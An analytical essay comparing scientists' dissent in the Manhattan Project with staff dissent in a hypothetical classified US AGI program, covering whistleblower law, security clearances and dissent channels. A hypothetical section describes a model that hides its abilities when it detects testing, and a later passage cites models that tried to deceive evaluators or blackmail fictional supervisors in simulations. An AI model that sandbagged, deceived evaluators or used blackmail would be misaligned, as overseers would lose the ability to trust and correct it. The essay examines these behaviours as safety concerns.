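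Disagreements about policy, strategy or analysis are protected only if the employee has a reasonable concern that something is illegal or unconstitutional. The doctors and physicists who warned about fallout from the Trinity test would probably have qualified for protection under today's rules. Franck's committee and Szilard's petitioners probably would not, because they were arguing about how the government should use a weapon that worked as intended. The law therefore helps most with the kind of concern the Manhattan Project already handled best.

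### From the inspector general to Congress

Intelligence staff and contractors can send Congress a complaint through an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". Under a 1998 law, this includes a serious problem, abuse or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

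By law, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if it is, to send it to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees, with any comments. If both meet their deadlines, a credible complaint reaches the committees within three weeks. By comparison, Szilard's petition spent 13 days in the chain of command and never reached the president.

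The employee can go to the committees herself if the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions for protecting secrets. Szilard could have used such a right when Compton and Nichols misdescribed his petition, if he had known what they wrote.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent within 14 days. But the acting Director of National Intelligence consulted the White House, whose lawyers said much of it was subject to executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. Justice Department lawyers said the law did not require the director to forward the complaint,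 because a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and the director sent it to Congress on 25 September, about a month after receiving it.

The complaint led to an impeachment, so the route eventually worked, but the political stakes were unusually high. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, but a president can still claim privilege.

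The inspector general must keep the employee's name confidential unless the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. DeVine points out that this duty does not bind others who learn the name, such as a member of Congress or a reporter.

### Losing a clearance

An agency can end a researcher's work on a classified program by taking away her clearance, as the AEC did to Oppenheimer. The security clearance section of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title forbids officials to do this in retaliation for a lawful report, and she has 90 days to appeal within the agency. But she cannot appeal a suspension made for an investigation if it lasts a year or less, and the agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. AI research moves quickly, so the model she was worried about might already be in use by the time she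 got her access back.

If the internal appeal fails, she can ask for an outside review by a panel of inspectors general. *Making Lawful Disclosures*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, extends this review to contractors. The agency must consider the panel's recommendation but does not have to follow it.

She is very unlikely to get help from a court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan had lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial. It treated the denial as a prediction about security, and left such predictions to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provided otherwise.

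Lower courts have applied the ruling broadly. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him because his job required one. He claimed that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his constitutionally protected speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* that *Egan* barred it from reviewing any of these claims. Another appeals court refused to hear a retaliation claim by a contractor's former employee, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*.

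The government has a reasonable argument for this rule. Judges have little experience predicting who will leak secrets, and a trial could expose more secrets. But the rule also lets an agency punish someone for a protected report, give a security reason, and never defend that reason before an independent judge. The Supreme Court left Congress room to change this, but Congress's 2014 law on retaliation through clearances gave employees no right to sue.

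### The record of official dissent channels

Whistleblower laws mainly cover wrongdoing and danger. Several agencies also have a channel for employees who simply think a decision is wrong. *Stifling Dissent*, published in 2020 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviews six agencies' channels and distinguishes those that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that must resolve it. Agencies mostly use the second kind for technical disputes.

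| Channel | Who can use it | Must the agency resolve the dispute? | Use and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel, 1971 | Directly hired staff | No, but they usually get a reply within 60 days | Usually 5 to 10 messages a year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Differing Professional Opinions, 1980 | Staff and contractors | Yes | About 3 a year from 2010 to 2018. Most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120 |
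| Energy Department's Differing Professional Opinions, 2005 | Staff and contractors | Yes, on technical questions of safety, health and the environment | No count in POGO's review |
| NASA's dissenting opinions, after the 2003 *Columbia* disaster | NASA staff | Yes | No central count. Two cases took four to seven months |

The Defense Department had no protected channel for dissent on policy when POGO published its review. Two members of Congress had tried to create one in 2019 and failed. The gap matters because the department is one of the more likely agencies to run a government AGI program.

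State Department employees have occasionally changed policy through the Dissent Channel. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes criticized the department's overlapping lines of authority for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and its leaders reconsidered their approach to the region. More often, the department restates existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, heard much later that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

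The channel has also failed to get a dissenter's own words to Congress. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a memo by Thomas Boyatt, who had criticized American policy on Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a document that mixed passages from the memo with other material to hide what Boyatt had written. Kissinger said this protected diplomats who had dissented in confidence.

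The NRC's process is much better suited to a dispute over a dangerous machine. All sides first agree on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for a manager to answer a different question. At least three people then review the case, preferably experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and the dissenter can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The dissenter can also appeal. In 2019 the agency clarified its rules in response to one employee's dissent about reactor fuel, although it had initially rejected his argument.

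Even so, every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had used the NRC process reported at least one negative consequence, such as being left out of meetings. The group was small, and these were the dissenters' own impressions, not confirmed reprisals. But in a 2015 agency-wide survey, 20 percent of respondents did not believe they could raise a concern without fear of retaliation.

At the State Department, investigators confirmed reprisals by two ambassadors, one in the 1970s and one in the 1990s. The first received no penalty, and the second received a formal reprimand but kept her job. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go".

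The Department of Energy tells employees to try lower-level processes before filing a differing professional opinion. When a contractor's employee files one, the department can pick a senior manager at that contractor to make the first decision, though the employee can appeal to headquarters. The department had punished contractors for retaliating against whistleblowers only three times in 20 years, once with just a stern letter, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*. These contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories, so their record is relevant to any plan for AI companies to build a secret system for the government.

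Some former officials told POGO that people rarely use the channels because they can raise disagreements informally. This is plausible where leaders welcome criticism, but low use could also mean that people are afraid to use the channels. It is also unclear whether the law protects people who do. The federal Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases, told POGO that the question was "untested".

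### Laws written for AI

"A Right to Warn" complained that whistleblower laws mostly cover lawbreaking. Only a few states also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). If the law protected only reports that a company broke its own safety policy, a company could reduce its exposure by adopting a weaker policy. LawAI's 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* recommend basing protection on how serious and likely the danger is. Federal law already protects railroad workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith.

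None of the three main AI measures would do much for someone in a classified US program:

- **The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act** is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it was still in the Senate's health and labor committee in June 2026. LawAI explains that it would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI even when no one had broken a law. This could help a contractor's employee if her company fired her. But unless Congress also provided for court review of clearance decisions, *Egan* would still apply to those.
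- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees of leading AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would probably rule out much of what a classified program did. A state also cannot give anyone permission to disclose federal secrets.
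- **European Union rules** extend the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of its AI Act. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the whistleblower rules leave laws on classified information in place. They would not reach a secret program in the United States.

Twenty-two groups have endorsed Senator Grassley's bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill is partly a response to company exit agreements that discourage former employees from talking to the government. Those agreements are a real problem at today's companies, but in a classified program the more serious threats would be prosecution and the loss of a clearance.

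### A channel that must reach a decision

Hastings-Woodhouse bases her proposed dissent channel on the NRC's. Members of an internal audit team could sit on the panel, contractors could use the channel, and dissenters could appeal. She also wants Congress to clarify that whistleblower law protects people who use the channel.

The boldest part of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is her change to the legal standard. An employee might be unable to show a "substantial and specific danger" from a model whose abilities nobody fully understands, so she would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard suits a field in which experts disagree widely about the risks, but it is very broad, since a worried researcher could believe this about almost any disclosure. If everyone receiving the reports has a clearance, the main drawback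 would be time spent on weak complaints. The standard would be much harder to defend for disclosures to the press.

The surrogate may protect a dissenter's anonymity less well in a classified program than at the NRC. Because of compartmentalization, perhaps five people would have seen a particular test result, and a manager could easily guess which of them had complained. The NRC survey also suggests that dissenters can be treated badly even when the rules are good. A study commissioned by the NRC in 2013 found that leaders' commitment was probably the most important factor in whether such a channel worked.

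A panel that takes months would also be too slow for a danger that appears during training. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run through a single designated contact. They might have to justify the pause within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer one. A board of experts would make the final decision. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and reviewers would have to respond quickly. The stronger version is better when there are only hours to act, and an hour's pause for a false alarm would do relatively little harm.

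### A researcher who thinks a model is deceiving its testers

Suppose a researcher works for an AI company that is training a secret model for the NSA. She notices that the model can plan a difficult cyberattack in ordinary use but fails at similar tasks when its written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. She concludes that it is hiding its abilities. Her manager thinks it fails because the test questions are worded differently, and the data so far fit both explanations. She wants training to stop until they know who is right.

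1. **Her manager and his superiors.** The law protects her report even if she makes it aloud and as part of her job. But nobody has to stop training or give her a reasoned answer. She is also on weaker legal ground if the evidence shows only a possible danger, because the law asks for a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific one.
2. **A dissent channel, if the program has one.** An NRC-style panel would suit her case, since the dispute is technical. But the whistleblower laws do not require the program to have such a channel, and training could finish long before a panel reported.
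3. **The inspector general.** She can present the test results and ask the inspector general to treat them as an urgent concern. Her manager could call it a difference of professional opinion, and the inspector general's staff might not know enough about AI to judge. There is also some risk in this step. In 2012 the NRC's inspector general referred an engineer, Lawrence Criscione, for prosecution after he sent Congress an unclassified report on the danger to a reactor if a dam upstream failed. The prosecutor declined to bring a case.
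4. **The congressional committees, through the Secretary of Defense.** The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department's inspector general handles urgent concerns from its staff. If the inspector general finds the complaint credible, the committees should have it within three weeks of her filing it. The White House could delay it, as it did in 2019.
5. **The committees directly.** If the inspector general turns her down, she can go to them herself after giving notice and getting security instructions. The notice tells the people she is complaining about what she is going to do. The committees can question officials and threaten the program's budget, but they cannot simply order the NSA to stop a training run.
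6. **An appeal if she loses her access.** The agency might suspend her clearance to investigate how she handled the test results. She would then be unable to see the evidence or work on the project, and she could not appeal for up to a year. If the agency later revoked her clearance, she could appeal inside the agency and then ask for the outside panel, but *Egan* would probably keep her out of court.

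She could also resign and say publicly that she had safety concerns, but she could not describe the secret results behind them, so outside experts could not check whether she was right. Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position when he left Los Alamos, except that he could not even say he had left in protest.

Her best chance may come before any of these steps. She could ask her manager to agree on a test that would settle the question, such as giving the model the same tasks without any signs of testing and comparing the results. If the gap disappeared, he would find it much harder to blame the wording of the questions. But he controls her time and her access to the model, and whistleblower law does not give her a right to run the test.

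## How far the comparison with AGI programs holds

A researcher inside a classified AI program would have legal routes that nobody in Chicago had in 1945, but the people deciding what to do about her warning might still behave like Stimson and Groves. Many writers assume that they would. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A government AGI program would share the bomb project's secrecy, haste and single chain of command.
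2. Those features caused the objections of 1945 to fail.
3. Safety staff in an AGI program would raise concerns of a similar kind.
4. So their objections would probably fail too.

*Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) makes the usual comparison. Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, writes that the bomb scientists knew the risks better than anyone but felt "impotent", and that AI researchers are now raising alarms as the bomb scientists did. He also writes that the bomb scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset. That was true of Szilard, but most of the written objections date from the last months of the war, and a large majority in the Chicago poll accepted eventual military use. Anyone who takes Szilard as typical will overestimate how many AI staff are likely to object.

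### Whether the program would be secret, hurried and under one command

The US government does not yet have a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. It relies on a voluntary accord with six companies. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). President Trump has also set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It coordinates agencies and has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but building AI is not among its tasks.

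Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a government takeover of AGI development in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He points out that people dismissed the bomb as a remote possibility until experiments had convinced most of the scientists, and that the government then moved quickly. He expects the same shift as AGI gets closer, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024) accepts his premises that current investment will produce AGI and that armed forces will need it, but disputes that a secret national project follows from them. The objection is sound, because a government can also buy the technology it needs.

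In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina doubt the whole parallel. They note that refugees from Europe and wartime conscription had made most of the relevant experts available to the Army, whereas AI experts are spread across competing businesses. They also thought no AI project would get comparable funding. The bomb cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion today, and in 2019 they could imagine the world spending that much on AI only over several decades.

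The point about money is weaker now that private funding for AI has passed $1 trillion. But that money came from investors, so a government program would have to absorb or hire companies with tens of thousands of employees and customers throughout the economy. Those companies would be harder to keep secret than Los Alamos, which the Army could hide on a mesa. A more likely arrangement is a secret program for the most advanced training runs and their test results, inside an industry that stays partly public.

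Inside that core, the rules could be stricter than Groves's. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) starts from Los Alamos and argues that protecting AI from foreign governments would take unprecedented security. That security would have to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy, unlike a plutonium plant.

Planners could also choose a more open design. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes government data centers disconnected from outside networks, but also facilities where academics and other outside scientists could study the models. An article in Lawfare recommends the Apollo program as a better template because it drew on much more of society. Openness might give a worried engineer more people to turn to, but it would not ensure that those people listened.

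Haste is easier to predict than secrecy, because people usually propose such a program to beat China. But the time pressure would differ. The Chicago scientists had eight weeks between the Franck Report and Hiroshima, and Groves could count the soldiers who died in each of those weeks. A race for AGI has no obvious end date, so staff might get a new chance to object at every training run, or they might repeatedly be told to wait until the rival is no longer so close.

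A rival may not be racing. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb program, because its physicists expected the work to take three or four years and the war industry needed the workers and materials. The Americans did not know this. Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake in the late 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Official estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, and he and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. The government classified the new estimate above top secret, which helped the false belief persist.

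A safety researcher who asked for a slower pace could be told that classified intelligence about a rival rules it out, and she would have no way to check. Competitors in AI plainly exist, so an entirely imaginary race is less likely than in 1942, but only a few officials would claim to know whether another government was running a crash program. Correcting a false belief about a rival might not help much. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, his colleagues had access to the same information and stayed.

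### What defeated the objections of 1945

An opinion article in Common Dreams blames wartime secrecy for suppressing the atomic scientists' dissent, but secrecy was only part of the cause. It left the Franck committee with poor information about the bomb's power and kept the petitioners from correcting what Compton and Nichols wrote about them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Two of the researchers it covers, Zaidi and Dafoe, conclude that secrecy can severely damage an organization's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation needs.

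Secrecy and hierarchy don't fully explain why dissent failed in the Manhattan Project. The project was just as secret and hurried when it acted on warnings about accidents, so those conditions weren't enough to defeat an objection. They also weren't the only obstacle, since Bohr and Szilard got around the chain of command, spoke directly to the people with influence, and were still refused. Staff at today's AI companies have had much better access to their leaders than the Chicago scientists did, but those leaders have still mostly declined to do what staff asked.

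Secrecy and a single chain of command make objections more likely to reach decision-makers late or distorted. Once an objection reaches them, their response depends more on what they would have to give up by acting on it. An AGI program could therefore have excellent channels for raising objections and still refuse every request to slow down.

The objectors were also a minority who disagreed among themselves. Some wanted to demonstrate the bomb and others wanted to keep it secret, so the Scientific Panel could truthfully report a split and then choose a side. Compartmentalization deepened the disagreement by keeping like-minded people apart, but did not create it. More than a thousand AI employees have signed a single statement, but they could agree on it only because it asked for very little.

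Martin and Halina find that AI resembles the Manhattan Project in one respect: technical specialists are good at creating a technology but often have little influence over how others use it. They weaken the example by saying the Franck Report opposed any military use, leaving out the committee's conditions as Compton had before them. The general point still holds, and because it does not depend on secrecy, it would also apply to engineers who sold an ordinary product to the Pentagon.

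Another opinion article, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Each view fits a different period. Szilard and Einstein had great influence in 1939, when they urged Roosevelt to start a program that he could not have run without physicists. By July 1945, the plants were producing bomb material and the Army could finish the bomb without Szilard. If AI researchers are in a similar position, they could bargain most effectively over safety rules before joining a government program, while it still needs their agreement.

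### A system that might not do what its builders intend

The concerns themselves are even less alike. Franck and Szilard feared a bomb that worked, whereas safety staff mostly fear an AI system that pursues something its builders did not intend. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies this danger, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligent AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". His worry is closer to Teller's question about the atmosphere, which the project took seriously within days, than to Szilard's petition. Leaders who want to win a race also have a reason to take his worry seriously, because a system that escapes their control is of no use to them.

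This difference alone would suggest that safety staff have a better chance than the petitioners had, but Teller's colleagues could use physics to answer him. Martin and Halina stress that the Manhattan Project inherited about half a century of atomic and nuclear research, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, natural or artificial. After the Trinity test, everyone involved knew that the bomb worked, but researchers do not agree on how they would recognize AGI. A model could also pass every test its builders had thought of and still be dangerous.

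Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses the Manhattan Project's question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere to criticize AI warnings. It argues that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability, and that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable once extinction enters the calculation. It praises the physicists for investigating until the evidence could support a decision, and asks for the same discipline from people like Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

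The request for discipline is fair, but the history supports a different burden of proof. Compton wanted a firm conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Teller did not have to prove that it would. A program that followed Compton's example would expect its managers to show that a model was safe enough to train, instead of waiting for safety staff to prove that it was dangerous.

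This rule has limits, since no program could stop for every imaginable catastrophe. Teller had named a specific reaction, and his colleagues could work out what would sustain or stop it. A safety researcher who wants her concern treated the same way would need to describe how a failure could happen and what test result would change her mind.

She might still meet experts who disagree with her. Scher reports that in a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone if development continues. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the fear of a takeover overblown. According to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the risk at about 50 percent, while Evan Hubinger had said only that it was above 10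 percent. Irving does not expect his estimate to drop below 10 percent or rise above 90 percent before the outcome is known.

These are personal judgments, with no calculation like Bethe's to support them. A program director could find a respected scientist to support almost any decision, and if Irving is right, agreement would come too late to be useful. LeCun's skepticism would not necessarily help the director. He thinks the biggest danger is centralized control of AI, which is a reason to object to a government AGI program.

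Several authors in Hatz's review contrast this disagreement with the consensus about nuclear danger after Hiroshima. But the scientists of June 1945 wrote before Hiroshima, when hardly anyone outside the project knew there was a danger to agree on. In this respect, they were closer to today's AI staff than the contrast suggests.

Evidence has also started to come from AI systems. TVW describes the break-ins at real companies, as well as models that tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors in simulations. A manager can dismiss a simulation as artificial. Although a real break-in is undeniable, the manager can still treat it as a security fault, fix it and carry on, even if the safety staff see it as a sign that their methods of control are failing.

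The dispute would then be about the remedy. If a researcher wants another week of tests or a better barrier around one model, she is asking for something like the changes engineers made to the tanks at Oak Ridge. If she thinks nobody knows how to control the kind of system the program exists to build, she is asking its leaders to abandon their goal or postpone it indefinitely. They would be giving up as much as Roosevelt would have under Bohr's proposal, even though her concern is technically about an accident. The Foundation for American Innovation's plan would make safety research part of the program's official purpose, which should help with the smaller request.

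Safety staff could also object to misuse or to the race to build AGI, and for those objections the comparison with 1945 is close. An engineer who thought the military would misuse a reliable model could be told, much as the Chicago scientists were, that the decision belonged to other people.

### Other employers and a paid role

An AI researcher who disagrees with her employer can usually find another employer. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic caught the attention of some legislators, although policy experts had thought new laws unlikely in that session of Congress. Rotblat was not allowed to explain why he left the Manhattan Project, and no one in Congress could ask him.

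This advantage would shrink if the government brought the leading companies into one program, because those companies are also the obvious alternative employers. Anyone who left would have to keep the classified evidence secret. Departures by worried staff would also leave the program with a higher proportion of people who were not worried, which may already be happening at the companies.

Scientists can also refuse to join at all. An essay in Scientific American holds up Lise Meitner, one of the physicists who first explained nuclear fission, as a model for AI researchers. She turned down an invitation to join the Manhattan Project, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Her refusal kept her conscience clear, but the project could go on without her because it had plenty of other physicists.

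Safety staff also have a job title that nobody had in 1945. They do not have to justify taking an interest in the dangers, and they often run the tests that reveal them. But management can use them as an excuse not to hear dissent from others. Officials argued that Truman had not needed to see the petition because the Scientific Panel already represented the scientists. A program director could say the same about his safety team, or about the auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord. In both cases, the people running the program choose who argues for caution.

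Money may also keep people quiet, or keep them in their jobs. The physicist Michael Nielsen raised this in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), a talk he gave before a screening of the film to an audience that included many AI workers. He recalled meeting a senior employee of an AI company at a party who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent, but said that in the meantime they got a nice house and car. One remark proves little, and the person may have been joking. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, according to Nautilus. Staff on government salaries would not have shares, but concern for their careers and clearances can also keep people quiet or in their jobs.

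In the remarks reproduced in *Linkpost Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*, Nielsen is more interested in what participants chose to do than in whether anyone listened to them. Robert Wilson joined the bomb project because he feared Germany. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but stayed and regretted it. Nielsen thinks the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall probably acted out of moral conviction but made a terrible mistake. Rotblat did not expect his departure to affect the bomb, but it eventually led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

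The analogy concerns what happens after safety staff object, so it depends on their objecting in the first place. Wilson's case is a reminder that many will have doubts and keep working. The case of Fuchs and Hall suggests that a program may distrust those who do speak up, because a security officer cannot easily tell whether someone with moral objections will also leak secrets, and may stop trying to tell after one real leak.

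### Hindsight and the evidence of one program

Franck and Szilard were right to expect a nuclear arms race, but that does not establish that a demonstration would have prevented it or that they should have won the argument. One reader of the linkpost thought that choices with such distant and uncertain consequences limit how far we can judge the people who made them. Another replied that the important consequences were not distant, since the Cuban missile crisis came within twenty years, and that people at the time could make decent guesses. The Franck Report's forecasts support the second reader on the arms race, but the committee also doubted that retaliation would deter anyone.

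Nielsen warns against the same error in the project's defenders. People now justify the bomb by saying that it ended the war, that deterrence worked, or that someone was bound to build it, but those reasons seem to have played little part in most participants' early thinking. He also thinks that less than 80 years is far too short a time to call deterrence a success.

AI managers may be unable to tell a correct warning from a false alarm when they receive it. How things turn out is therefore a poor guide to whether they listened to their staff.

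The evidence also comes from one program. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe on the danger of generalizing from a single case with a possibly biased record, and the philosopher Toby Ord on the lack of any direct counterfactual. Comparisons within the project, such as those between Chicago and Los Alamos or between accident warnings and petitions, provide more than one observation, but the observations are not independent because Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer appear in nearly all of them. The Soviet bomb project was also secret and hurried, but it would be a poor guide to an American program because its scientists worked for Stalin.

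The historical record probably also overrepresents dissent that failed. Historians have spent decades tracing a petition that had no effect, but if an engineer persuaded a colonel over lunch to change a procedure, there may be no document of it.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the cases are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make bold proposals thinkable. This is a good reason to study the Manhattan Project, but it does not support the four-step argument, which makes a prediction and so depends on similarity. Her review sorts the literature into early governance, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no category for dissent inside a program.

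One warning she takes from Ord does not depend on a close match between the Manhattan Project and AGI programs. Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, and Ord concludes from this that an AI project should not put off its safety work until just before it succeeds, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time left to do it.
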